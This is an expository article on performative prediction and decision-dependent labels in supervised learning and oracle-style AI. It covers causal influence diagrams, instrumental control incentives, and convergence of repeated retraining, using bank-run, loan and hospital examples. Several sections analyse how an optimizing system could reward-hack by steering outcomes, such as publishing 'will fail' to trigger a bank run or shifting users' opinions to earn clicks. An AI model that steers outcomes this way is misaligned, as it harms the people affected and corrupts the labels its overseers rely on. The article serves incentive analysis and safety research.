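# Decision-dependent labels and feedback loops in supervised learning for question-answering systems

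## What it means for a label to depend on the answer

Supervised learning trains a computer system on examples that each pair a question with a label, which is the answer recorded as correct. The question can be a photograph, with a label naming the main object in it, or a loan applicant's file, with a label recording whether the applicant repaid. The system produces an answer, and a formula called the loss turns the gap between that answer and the label into a number that is larger when the gap is larger. Training adjusts the system's internal settings, called parameters, to reduce the average loss over many examples. The system is then deployed, which means people use it to answer questions that nobody has labelled yet.

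A question-answering system receives a question and acts only by returning an answer. Writers on AI safety often call it an oracle. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) compare proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. They count ordinary supervised learning as question answering, along with machine translation and the calculation of mortgage default probabilities. They see a safety advantage in such systems because the systems do not directly affect the world or plan far ahead. The answers can still have considerable indirect effects if people read and believe them.

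### The independence assumption

Supervised learning normally assumes that the system's answer has no causal effect on the label used to score it. Under this independence assumption, answers and labels can still be related, since a good system's answers match the labels most of the time. The standard theory builds the assumption in by treating questions and labels as draws from one fixed probability distribution. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of what happens when predictions do affect the data, describes such a source of data as "impervious to any model's predictions".

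The assumption is often plainly true. If someone labelled a photograph "dog" ten years before the model existed, the model's output cannot change that label. Theorem proving is a slightly less obvious case, which Everitt and colleagues also consider safe. A program checks each proof after the system produces it, so the verdict varies with the proof, but the rules for a valid proof stay the same whatever the system submits.

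Whether a label depends on the answer needs more careful judgement in forecasting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to give probabilities for news events, using 5,120 questions with prediction dates between July 2024 and January 2025. The model received only articles published before each question's cut-off date. A separate language model, which never received the forecasts, looked up the outcomes. The paper describes these outcomes as independent of the model, which was true in this set-up because the events had ended before training began.

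*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lacks that protection. Its system puts questions to a model at 20:00 each day, looks for the outcomes at 20:30 the next day, and updates the model on the results. One sample question is whether the high in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F, which a forecast can't change. A forecast might change a share price, though, so for questions of that kind the assumption that the answer doesn't affect the label holds only as long as nobody acts on the forecasts overnight. The live schedule prevents leakage, in which the outcome reaches the model before it answers, but it doesn't prevent the model's answer from affecting the outcome.

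A label is decision-dependent when its value or distribution depends on what the system, or an earlier version of it, answered. Suppose depositors, journalists and regulators trust a question-answering system, and someone asks it whether a particular bank will fail within the month. The label will be the bank's status at the end of the month. The system answers that the bank will fail, the answer spreads, and depositors withdraw their money. Even a sound bank cannot pay all its depositors at once, so this one fails, and the system's loss on the question is close to zero. Everitt and colleagues give a similar example in which a trusted system predicts that a company's stock will be worthless in a week, the company goes bankrupt, and the system receives full reward.

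### Four routes from the answer to the label

Most familiarly, a label depends on the answer when people act on the answer before the label is determined, as in a bank run. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020), which started the machine-learning theory of the subject, gives the example of a bank that estimates a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Economists had worried about this effect long before. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any authoritative economic forecast would disturb the economy it was about, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani later distinguished public predictions, which can alter events, from private ones, which they held cannot. The loan example shows that a prediction need not be public to alter events, since a single loan officer can act on an estimate the bank never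 publishes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji et al., 2025) concludes that an institution that adopts a predictive system has made a policy change and should evaluate it as one.

A system's answer can also change a label without changing the world, if the person who writes the label reads the answer first. For example, an analyst deciding whether a hurried merger counts as a bank failure may be swayed by seeing the system's "will fail" on the screen. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this influence with 410 annotators, who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Some worked unaided, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. Those who saw suggestions adopted them often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly, and language models scored higher when evaluated against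 the new labels. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because the failure rate on simple comprehension checks did not differ significantly between conditions.

The size of this effect probably depends on how subjective the task is. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* used themes on which reasonable people disagree. In a more objective task, checking AI-made annotations of emissions tables, *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found only a weak tendency to leave errors uncorrected. An easy precaution is to have annotators record their own judgement before they see the model's output, as they did in *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text.

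Sometimes the answer determines which labels exist without changing the value of any label. For example, a refused loan has no repayment record. Suppose a lender turns away the 200 of 1,000 applicants that its system rates worst. If half of those 200 would have repaid, the system has made 100 mistakes that will never appear in the data. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. It was known earlier in medicine as verification bias, where doctors who send only some patients for the definitive test get a skewed estimate of how accurate their diagnoses are. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the two and notes that patient characteristics, clinicians' judgement and available resources all affect who gets tested.

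The bank can also end up without a label. If the forecast prompts a regulator to arrange a takeover, a dataset of failures and survivals may have no row for that bank. Forecasting researchers routinely drop cases whose outcomes are hard to establish. Han and colleagues exclude questions whose outcome they cannot retrieve, and Turtel and colleagues discard those they cannot resolve with confidence. Such exclusions make labels depend on the answer only if the answer helps determine which questions resolve.

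The last way an answer can affect a label is through training text. A language model learns largely by predicting the next word in existing documents, so the documents supply the labels. Once models write some of those documents, one model's answer becomes another model's label. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) describes the steps: models draft, people choose what to publish, ranking and moderation systems determine what stays visible, and some of what survives enters the next training set. An answer that calls a bank insolvent could reach a later model through the articles that quoted it, even if the bank never got into trouble. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the sentence "The model moves the data" to sum up the single phenomenon behind this loop and the older ones in recommendation and credit.

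These routes affect labels at different times. When people act on an answer, or a labeller reads it, the answer can change the label that will be used to score it. Refused loans and recycled text mostly affect the labels from which later versions of the system learn. One lender can easily have both problems, since charging a high rate makes accepted applicants more likely to default, and refusing the others means the lender never learns whether they would have repaid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, describes a taxonomy that calls the first an "outcome" loop and the second a "model" loop, and allows them to occur together.

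The same review describes a related effect, called strategic classification, in which the answer changes the question. For example, a patient who knows that high-risk patients get extra follow-up care may exaggerate symptoms at the discharge interview. This also violates the assumption that the data distribution is fixed, but here the patient's description changes, while their actual chance of returning to hospital may stay the same.

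### Self-fulfilling, self-negating and merely out of date

A prediction is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the predicted outcome more likely, and self-negating if publishing it makes the outcome less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an everyday example of each. A platform that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic service that predicts a road will be clear sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

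Whether an answer makes itself true or false depends on who reads it and what they can do about it, not on its wording alone. "The bank will fail" is self-fulfilling if depositors hear it and withdraw their money, and self-negating if the central bank hears it and lends. The effect can also be partial. Hardt models outcomes as having a component that the model does not affect. For example, how long people watch a video depends partly on where the platform puts it and partly on how good it is. Likewise, the quality of a bank's existing loans does not depend on the answer.

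Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions leave different traces in the records, and errors in self-fulfilling ones are harder to detect. Fybish and Susnjak work with two hospital models. One estimates the risk that a patient will die, and a high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The record shows a correct prediction whether or not the patient would have lived with treatment. The other model estimates the risk that a discharged patient will have to come back, and a high estimate triggers follow-up care that may prevent the return. If it does, the record shows a false alarm, although the system has done what the hospital wanted. Someone will at least notice the false alarms, but retraining on them could still go wrong. The new model may learn that such patients are safe, and the hospital may then stop the care that kept them from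 returning.

In ordinary drift, the relation between question and label changes for reasons unrelated to the model's answers. For example, if interest rates rise and more banks fail, a model trained on calm years becomes less accurate. Machine-learning researchers use "concept drift" for change in the data from any source. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) divides it into performative drift, which a model's own predictions cause, and intrinsic drift, which has any other cause. Telling them apart requires knowing whether the labels would have changed had nobody used the answers. This is hard to determine from a single stream of data, especially since both kinds can occur together. Practitioners often retrain on fresh data without trying to identify the cause. Perdomo and colleagues observe that retraining is the standard response to distribution shifts of every kind.

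### Influence and incentive

Whether an answer changes its label depends on who reads the answer, what they do, and how the label is recorded. This is a separate question from whether training favours answers *because* they change the label, which depends on the training process. The two questions are easy to confuse, and the bank case shows why that is a mistake.

A system that predicts bank failures may be trained only on banks that had failed or survived before it existed. Once deployed, its prediction may well start a run on a bank and so change the label, but its training data included no runs that it had caused. Everitt and colleagues expect such a system to keep acting as if its answer did not affect the label, whether or not it does. They ascribe the same causal structure to Tool AI, the proposal to build AI that only computes and displays answers for people to use. Such a system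 can cause a bank failure, much as a careless newspaper can, even though nothing in its training selected for bank failures.

Now suppose the developers publish each answer, wait until the end of the month, and train on what happened. The data now includes runs caused by the system. Training that only fits the labels will push the system towards "fail" for banks that resemble the ones that collapsed, which could do plenty of harm. Optimisation that also accounts for how each possible answer changes the label pushes further towards "fail", because answering "will fail" causes a run that makes the answer correct, while answering "will survive" leaves the bank's fate open and risks a large training loss.

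Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing loss learning and steering. A video platform can lower its loss by learning what viewers like, or by steering them towards viewing patterns that fit its predictions. Steering can occur only if the model influences the data and the training process somehow registers that one answer led to easier labels than another would have. Under those conditions, a stronger optimiser makes the problem worse, because the more thoroughly it searches over answers and their effects, the more likely it is to find answers that score well by causing the bank to fail.

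## What causal diagrams show about the system's incentives

A score can reward a system for changing its label only if the system's answer affects the label and the label affects the score. A causal influence diagram shows whether both links are present. Influence diagrams were first used to help people make decisions. Since 2019, a group of researchers, several of them at DeepMind, has used them to predict what a machine-learning system will do if it is good at maximising its score.

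Each node in the diagram is a variable. A decision node is something the system chooses, such as its answer. A utility node is a number the system is supposed to maximize, such as its reward. All other nodes are chance nodes. Arrows into chance and utility nodes stand for causal effects, so an outside change to one node can affect only the nodes that follow it along the arrows. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link, which means the system observes the variable at the arrow's start before it chooses.

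The diagram contains no numbers. To calculate with it, we add a probability distribution for every node except the decision. The system's policy, its rule for choosing an answer from what it observes, provides the distribution for the decision. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

### Supervised learning with and without the extra arrow

In their comparison of safety frameworks, Everitt and colleagues diagram ordinary supervised learning with a question, an answer, a state and a reward. The answer is the decision, the reward is the utility, and the state serves as the label. A dotted information link runs from the question to the answer. The reward depends on both the answer and the state because it measures whether they match. The absence of an arrow from the answer to the state represents the independence assumption.

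The diagram for self-fulfilling prophecies adds an arrow from the answer to the state, so the answer can affect the reward through the state. In the bank case, the answer affects the state by influencing depositors.

Whoever draws the diagram decides how much the "state" node includes. One node is enough for a bank run. When an analyst sees the system's answer before deciding whether a hurried merger counts as a failure, it helps to split the node in two, one for what happened to the bank and one for what the analyst recorded. The extra arrow then goes from the answer to the record and bypasses the bank node. Refused loans are harder to represent because the answer determines whether a label exists at all, and these diagrams are poorly suited to cases where one variable's value changes the structure of the rest.

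### Incentive without ability

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, ask which variables a system would benefit from controlling. They say that a system has an intervention incentive on a variable X if it could get a higher expected utility by choosing how X behaves as well as choosing its policy:

$$\max_{\pi,\,c^X} V^{\pi,\,c^X} \;>\; \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}$$

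Here π is a policy, V is expected utility, and c<sup>X</sup> is a replacement for whatever process normally determines X. Decision analysts already called the gain the value of control, and Shachter and Heckerman explained it as the amount a decision-maker should be willing to pay a hypothetical wizard to set the variable.

One can find possible intervention incentives in the graph without knowing any probabilities. The first step is to remove useless information links, which come from observations that provide no information about the utility beyond what the system's other observations provide. In the paper's example, a program recommends calorie intake from a step count and an estimate of walking distance. The estimate is computed from the step count, so it adds no information and its link is removed. The reduced graph permits an intervention incentive on X exactly when a directed path,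 one that follows the arrows, leads from X to a utility node.

In the two supervised learning diagrams, the only information link runs from the question to the answer. This link stays because whether an answer is correct depends on the question. An arrow also runs directly from the state to the reward. The criterion is therefore met in the diagram for self-fulfilling prophecies, as the paper says, but also in the diagram for ordinary supervised learning, where the answer can't affect the state.

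For example, suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and banks of a certain type fail 30% of the time regardless of what anyone predicts. The system's best answer is "will survive", which has an expected score of 0.7. If the system could control whether the bank failed, it could score 1. It therefore has an intervention incentive, even though it has no way to affect the bank.

An intervention incentive on the label doesn't distinguish safe supervised learning from dangerous supervised learning. One also has to check whether the system can influence the label, by looking for a path from the answer to the state. *Understanding Agent Incentives* does this for the counterfactual oracle, which is designed to ensure that the system never has the incentive and the ability at the same time.

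I wouldn't write off the older notion, though its authors are

 clear that a system can do nothing about a variable its decisions don't reach. Diagrams leave things out. *Understanding Agent Incentives* mentions a Super Mario game in which the right sequence of moves makes the console run arbitrary code, a path that no designer would have drawn. An intervention incentive on the label is a warning that if such a path exists, perhaps because a labeller has been reading the answers, using it could pay.

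### Instrumental control incentives

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, object that the 2019 definition counts outcomes a system cannot bring about. By that definition a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. They propose a narrower concept, which Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call an instrumental control incentive. It is present on a variable X if, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

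$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \;\neq\; \mathbb{E}[U]$$

where both expectations take as given what the system has observed. The left-hand side is a mixed hypothetical. The system makes its usual decision, but X takes the value it would have had if the decision had been d. If the swap changes expected utility, then the system's influence on X matters to its score.

Suppose depositors now read the answers. If the system publishes "will fail", the bank fails 90% of the time, and if it publishes "will survive", the bank fails 30% of the time. The best answer is "will fail", which has an expected score of 0.9, compared with 0.7 for "will survive". If "will fail" is instead scored against the fate the bank would have had under "will survive", its expected score drops to 0.3, so there is an instrumental control incentive on the bank's fate. If nobody reads the answers, the bank's fate is the same under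 either answer, so the score doesn't change and there is no such incentive.

The graphical test is simpler than the old test and suits this problem much better, because its result changes when the independence assumption fails. A graph permits an instrumental control incentive on a variable X exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Of the two diagrams, only the self-fulfilling one has such a path.

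The new criterion also helps in larger diagrams. *Agent Incentives* considers a system that chooses posts for a user and is rewarded for clicks. The older criterion flags every variable except the decision, including the user's earlier opinions, which the posts cannot change. The new criterion flags only the clicks and the user's opinions after seeing the posts. The paper suggests rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, which removes the path through changed opinions. However, if the click model learns from users whose opinions earlier posts had already changed, its training labels still reflect that influence.

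The concept still gives an awkward result when a prediction is self-negating. Suppose the central bank lends to the bank after reading "will fail", so that the bank then fails only 5% of the time, against 30% after "will survive". The best answer is "will survive", which scores 0.7, the same as if nobody had read the prediction. The system would score 0.95 if it could answer "will survive" and the bank still received the loan that "will fail" triggers. Under the definition, the system therefore has an instrumental control incentive, even though neither answer lets it exploit its influence over the loan.

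### Side effects, intent and where to draw the agent

Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), adds several refinements, including the impact incentive, which covers side effects. An impact incentive is present when every optimal policy moves a variable away from where some baseline policy would have left it, whether or not the move improves the score. A graph allows this incentive when both the variable and a utility node are downstream of the decision, even on separate branches.

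That describes the bank predictor trained only on historical cases. If the decision is the choice of prediction rule, it determines both the score on old banks and, after deployment, what depositors read about live ones. The decision therefore affects what happens to the live banks, but what happens to them has no path to the score. This rules out an instrumental control incentive but not an impact incentive.

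Carey also compares two definitions of intent. Under an existing definition, a system that follows the best policy intends to influence a variable if a worse policy would do as well given the same effect on that variable. Under Carey's new definition, the system intends the influence if the best policy would do no better than the worse one without that effect. The two definitions disagree in the bank-run example. If the bank run that "will fail" causes also followed the answer "will survive", that answer would score only 0.1, so by the existing definition the system did not intend to influence the bank's fate. Without the run, "will fail" would score 0.3, below the 0.7 for "will survive", so by the new definition it did. The new definition seems to me more useful here, since "will fail" outscores "will survive" only because of the run.

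When a system makes a series of decisions, whether one decision carries an incentive can depend on how the system makes the others. In Carey's example of a two-digit combination lock, the second digit doesn't matter if the first is wrong. The graphical test can still rule incentives out by treating every other decision as a chance node. If the required path is then missing, no policy for those decisions can create the incentive.

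A more troubling example in the thesis, which Carey credits to Paul Christiano, concerns Q-learning, in which a system learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and then takes the action with the highest estimate. A diagram that treats the whole system as an agent maximising reward shows an instrumental control incentive on the future state of its environment. The incentive disappears if the diagram instead covers only the component that picks the highest estimate, with the estimate as its utility. Yet the system itself hasn't changed, and any harmful influence on the future state may be just as finely tuned to the reward.

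The same thing can happen with a bank predictor that its developers retrain on outcomes. If the agent is defined as the deployed model, which reports whatever its stored parameters imply, the diagram may have no path from the bank's fate to the agent's utility, but the path appears once the agent includes the retraining. The lack of a path in a diagram of the deployed model is therefore weak evidence of safety unless the diagram also accounts for where the parameters came from.

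### What a graph leaves open

Under the graphical criterion, a missing path rules out an instrumental control incentive whatever the probabilities, but the presence of the path shows only that some set of probabilities would produce one. Carey proves the second part by constructing a case in which every variable on the path copies the one before it, so that the score equals the decision, though real depositors don't behave so exactly.

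*Understanding Agent Incentives* accepts that its graphs can overestimate incentives. It cites Christopher Meek's theorem that variables connected in the relevant way are dependent under almost all probability distributions, and suggests that a similar result probably holds for incentives. Even if it does, it would not show how large an incentive is. Suppose publishing "will fail" raises the chance of failure from 30% to 30.1%. The best answer is still "will survive", and the swap in the definition changes its score from 0.7 to 0.699. That counts as an instrumental control incentive, but it wouldn't change any answer. *Agent Incentives* states that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives.

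The method also needs the right diagram. Before drawing the arrow, the modeller has to find out whether depositors, traders or labellers act on an answer before the label is fixed. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, distinguishes between a model used as a theory of a world and a model used as a specification of how something should behave. If the diagram without the arrow is a theory, one bank run caused by an answer refutes it. If it is a specification, developers must keep answers away from anyone who could affect the label, and the same bank run means that somebody failed to do so.

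The largest assumption in the diagrams is that the agent "knows" the set-up it is in, either because its designers built it for that set-up or because earlier training prepared it, and that it chooses the best available policy. It isn't clear that an ordinary supervised learner does either. Its parameters may be frozen after deployment, and it may receive no reward.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the utility is then "a kind of fiction". They defend it using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which holds that a system can be treated as an agent with goals if doing so predicts its behaviour well, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to a goal. They argue that a frozen system still acts as if it were optimising its training reward, and they expect the stance to fit better as systems become more capable. *Understanding Agent Incentives* calls perfect rationality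 almost always unrealistic, but defends it as the limit that increasing intelligence approaches. The approach is useful in practice because, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues say in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, one can reason about incentives without fully understanding a system's internal workings.

This defence makes the stance testable, and how much that matters depends on whether the diagram has an arrow from answer to label. Without the arrow, a system that only fits its labels and one that optimises with full knowledge of its situation have the same best answer, because neither can change the label. With the arrow, their answers can differ. In the bank-run example, an optimiser that knows how depositors react answers "will fail". If a system instead starts out answering "will survive" and is retrained only on what then happens, 70% of such banks survive, so the labels keep favouring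 that answer. The diagram is the same for both systems but predicts only the optimiser's behaviour. Experiments are needed to find out which kind of system a particular training method produces.

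## Retraining on data the model has changed

Economists debated whether a published forecast can come true long before anyone retrained a model. Morgenstern (1928), in *Wirtschaftsprognose*, a book on economic forecasting, argued that it can't. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, divides his case into objections about data, processes and people. The first two objections are that economic samples are small and mixed, and that the mechanisms behind the business cycle are too irregular for anything better than loose laws. The third is that people, unlike the stars an astronomer studies, form expectations from a forecast and act on them, which can change the economy and make the forecast false.

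Better data might resolve the other objections, but the objection that people react to forecasts seems to lead to a regress. A forecaster who corrects for the public's reaction has to publish the corrected forecast, and the public will react to that too. Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty trying to outguess each other.

### A forecast that stays true after publication

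Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that the regress can end, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year. All three looked for a forecast that equals the outcome it causes. Grunberg and Modigliani studied market prices, while Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters to the predicted winner or to the underdog.

Let the response function R(p) give the probability of an event once someone has published the forecast p. The forecast is correct after publication if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. At least one fixed point exists if R is continuous, meaning that the probability never jumps as the forecast changes. The proof looks at the gap between the two:

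$$g(p) = R(p) - p$$

At p = 0 the gap R(p) − p equals R(0), which can't be negative because it is a probability. At p = 1 it equals R(1) − 1, which can't be positive. If the gap is continuous, it must therefore equal zero at some p from 0 to 1, where R(p) = p. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make the same argument by observing that anyone who draws R from the left edge of a unit square to the right edge without lifting the pencil has to touch the diagonal. For forecasts of several quantities at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result.

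The proof shows that publishing a forecast need not falsify it, but this is less useful to a working forecaster. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that the forecaster has to know R, which depends on how far people will believe the forecast. If they only half believe it, the fixed point is different.

Palacio-Vera's own model drops the assumption that forecasters know this. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road. It also contains "trackers", who do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a public forecast can be correct even if it would have been wrong in private, as when a sound bank fails because a trusted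 system predicted it would.

*On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) also showed that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless forecasters base it on a very narrow class of data.

Continuity can also fail in ordinary ways. Suppose a central bank saves every bank whose published risk of failure is at least 50%, and all other banks fail. No forecast is then correct. Perdomo and colleagues use this kind of response to show that retraining can go on forever. A developer who starts with a forecast of 100% sees the banks survive and changes it to 0%, then sees them fail and changes it back.

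*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) nevertheless shows that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect the data. The two results are compatible because the paper uses a different standard of accuracy, outcome indistinguishability, under which forecasts are accurate if a chosen set of statistical tests can't tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the forecast probabilities. In the rescue example, a forecaster could alternate between 50% and 49.9%. Half the banks would fail, so the forecasts would pass a test that groups the two values together, even though each forecast was badly wrong.

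### Retraining as a search for the fixed point

A developer can reach a fixed point without knowing R. Suppose a system publishes the probability that banks of a certain type will fail, and that

$$R(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p$$

A fifth of these banks fail when the forecast probability of failure is 0, and two fifths fail when it is 1. The loss is the squared error (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 for a bank that fails and 0 for one that survives. On any fixed set of records, the single forecast with the lowest average squared error is the observed failure rate. Retraining therefore replaces the old forecast p with R(p), the failure rate observed under that forecast.

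If the first forecast is 0.9, then 38% of the banks fail and the next forecast is 0.38. The next two forecasts are 0.276 and 0.255, and the sequence converges to 0.25, where R(0.25) = 0.25. Each round cuts the distance to 0.25 by a factor of five because the slope of R is 0.2.

Perdomo and colleagues extend this to models with many parameters. They write θ for the parameters, and in place of R they use a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of questions and labels that results from deploying the model. They measure how strongly the data respond by a sensitivity ε, a number for which

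$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

holds for every pair of models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance one has to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the bank example ε is 0.2, since changing the forecast by some amount changes the failure rate by a fifth of that amount.

A model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

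$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here z is a question with its label and ℓ is the loss. The performative optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a model that is the best fit to the data it produces:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

This definition keeps the data as the stable model made them while θ varies, whereas in the performative risk the data change with θ. A stable point is therefore the best θ for the data it helped produce, but this comparison ignores how a different θ would change those data.

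A stable point is also easier to confirm than an optimum. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note that a developer can confirm a stable point by retraining on the data the model produced and getting the same model back. Confirming an optimum requires knowing how every other model would have changed the data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point give a developer no reason to change the model, although a different model might have a lower loss on the data it would produce.

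### When retraining settles down

The main theorem in Perdomo and colleagues' paper gives conditions under which retraining reaches a stable point. Their conditions concern the shape of the loss and the sensitivity of the data:

- The loss is γ-strongly convex in the parameters, so it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola whose second derivative is γ.
- The loss is β-smooth in the data, so moving a data point by some distance changes the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the parameters, by at most β times that distance.
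- The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β.

Under these conditions there is exactly one stable point, and after k rounds of retraining

$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{PS}\rVert \le \left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert$$

The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given parameter setting the gradients of their average losses differ by at most βεd. Retraining the second model on its data gives a new setting where the gradient on that data is zero, so the gradient on the first model's data is at most βεd there. By strong convexity, this new setting is within βεd/γ of the best fit to the first model's data.

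So after one round, two models that were d apart are at most εβd/γ apart. If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round brings them closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. For squared error on a single forecast, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The contraction factor in the bank example is 0.2, which matches the sequence above.

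If the data respond too strongly to the model, retraining can fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists. For example, if R(p) = 1 − p, an extreme case of a self-negating forecast, the fixed point is 0.5, but a developer who starts at 0.9 moves to 0.1, then back to 0.9, and keeps alternating. Perdomo and colleagues give a case with unbounded labels in which retraining diverges to infinity from every starting point except the stable point.

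Repeated retraining can fail to converge when the loss has no curvature. In one example, the loss is a positive constant times yθ, θ lies between −1 and 1, and every label y equals εθ. A positive θ produces positive labels, for which the best setting is −1. That setting produces negative labels, for which the best setting is 1. Retraining flips the model between these extremes for any ε above zero, because with a linear loss even a tiny change in the labels can move the best setting from one extreme to the other. In ordinary supervised learning, a loss that is convex but not strongly convex usually just slows training. A loss with a kink, which violates smoothness, can cause similar oscillation during retraining.

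A strong response to the forecast can also create several stable points. If the bank in the bank-run example fails 90% of the time when the published risk is 50% or more, and 30% of the time when it is lower, then forecasts of 30% and 90% are both stable. Retraining that starts below 50% settles at 30%, even though the expected loss there is 0.21, compared with 0.09 at 90%.

### A simulation with loan applicants

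Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring dataset, 45% of which were defaults. They used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of an applicant's features into a probability of default, and added a penalty on large weights to make the loss strongly convex. After each deployment, the simulated applicants lowered their predicted risk by adjusting three of their ten features, which were their use of existing credit, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans. Each of the three changed by ε times its weight in the model.

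Retraining converged in a few rounds when the sensitivity ε was small and failed to converge when ε was large. The researchers also ran a version with only two features so that they could plot the performative risk. The stable point lay close to the performative optimum when ε was small, and the models oscillated when it was large.

The theorem's threshold is strict by comparison. The penalty set γ to about 0.054, and β was at least 2, so the theorem required ε to be below about 0.027. Of the values they tried for full retraining, only 0.01 was small enough. They also ran repeated gradient descent, in which the developer takes one small step on the current data and redeploys instead of refitting the model. None of these runs met the condition under which they had proved that the method converges, but it still converged when ε was small. The threshold for full retraining can't be weakened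 in general, because a weaker condition would include the counterexamples, but retraining can work much better on a particular dataset than in the worst case.

The simulation is indirect evidence about decision-dependent labels, because the applicants changed their features while the record of whether each one defaulted stayed the same. This is strategic classification, but the theorem also covers changes in labels.

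### What a lower loss would require

A stable forecast is accurate, so it may seem odd that another forecast could have a lower loss. In the bank example, the expected squared error of a published forecast p is

$$L(p) = \big(p-R(p)\big)^2 + R(p)\big(1-R(p)\big)$$

The squared gap is the loss from inaccuracy. The rest of the loss comes from unpredictability, and even a perfect forecaster incurs it because nobody knows which particular banks will fail. Unpredictability is greatest when half the banks fail and is zero when all or none do. A forecaster who can move the failure rate away from one half can therefore reduce the loss from unpredictability in exchange for some inaccuracy.

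With R(p) = 0.2 + 0.2p, the loss simplifies to 0.6p² − 0.2p + 0.2, which is lowest at p = 1/6.

| Published forecast | True probability | Cost of inaccuracy | Cost of unpredictability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (fixed point) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 1/6 (performative optimum) | 0.233 | 0.0044 | 0.1789 | 0.1833 |

The optimal forecast understates the risk. Announcing a failure rate of about 17% calms depositors enough to bring the actual rate down to 23%, and the benefit of more predictable outcomes outweighs the forecast's error.

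Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering makes this trade exact. Suppose the current data come from a model φ and a developer considers replacing it with θ. Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of θ on the data that φ produces. Then

$$PR(\theta) = \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi)) + \Big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\theta)) - \mathrm{Risk}(\theta, D(\phi))\Big]$$

Learning lowers the first term by fitting the current data better, while steering lowers the bracket by moving to data on which the new model does better. For the move from 0.25 to 1/6, the first term rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because 1/6 is a worse fit to banks that fail a quarter of the time. The bracket is −0.0111, which more than offsets that rise. All of the gain therefore comes from steering, and training that only fits its labels would not make this move.

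Here the steering saves some banks, but the squared error is the same whether the predictable outcome is survival or collapse, so the effect depends on which side of one half the forecast starts. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a biased coin, and with suitable numbers their example covers both the bank case and its mirror image. In the mirror image the fixed point is 0.75 and the optimum is 5/6, so if the event were a bank failure, the forecaster would lower the loss by exaggerating the danger and causing more failures.

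### The term that ordinary training leaves out

The gradient of the loss shows why retraining stops at 0.25. Write the expected loss as an average over the two possible labels:

$$L(p) = R(p)(1-p)^2 + \big(1-R(p)\big)p^2$$

The forecast appears in the squared errors and also inside R. If R stays constant while the squared errors change, the derivative is 2(p − R(p)). If the squared errors stay constant while R changes, it is R′(p) times the difference between the loss when the bank fails and the loss when it survives. That difference is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p. Together they give

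$$L'(p) = 2\big(p-R(p)\big) + R'(p)(1-2p)$$

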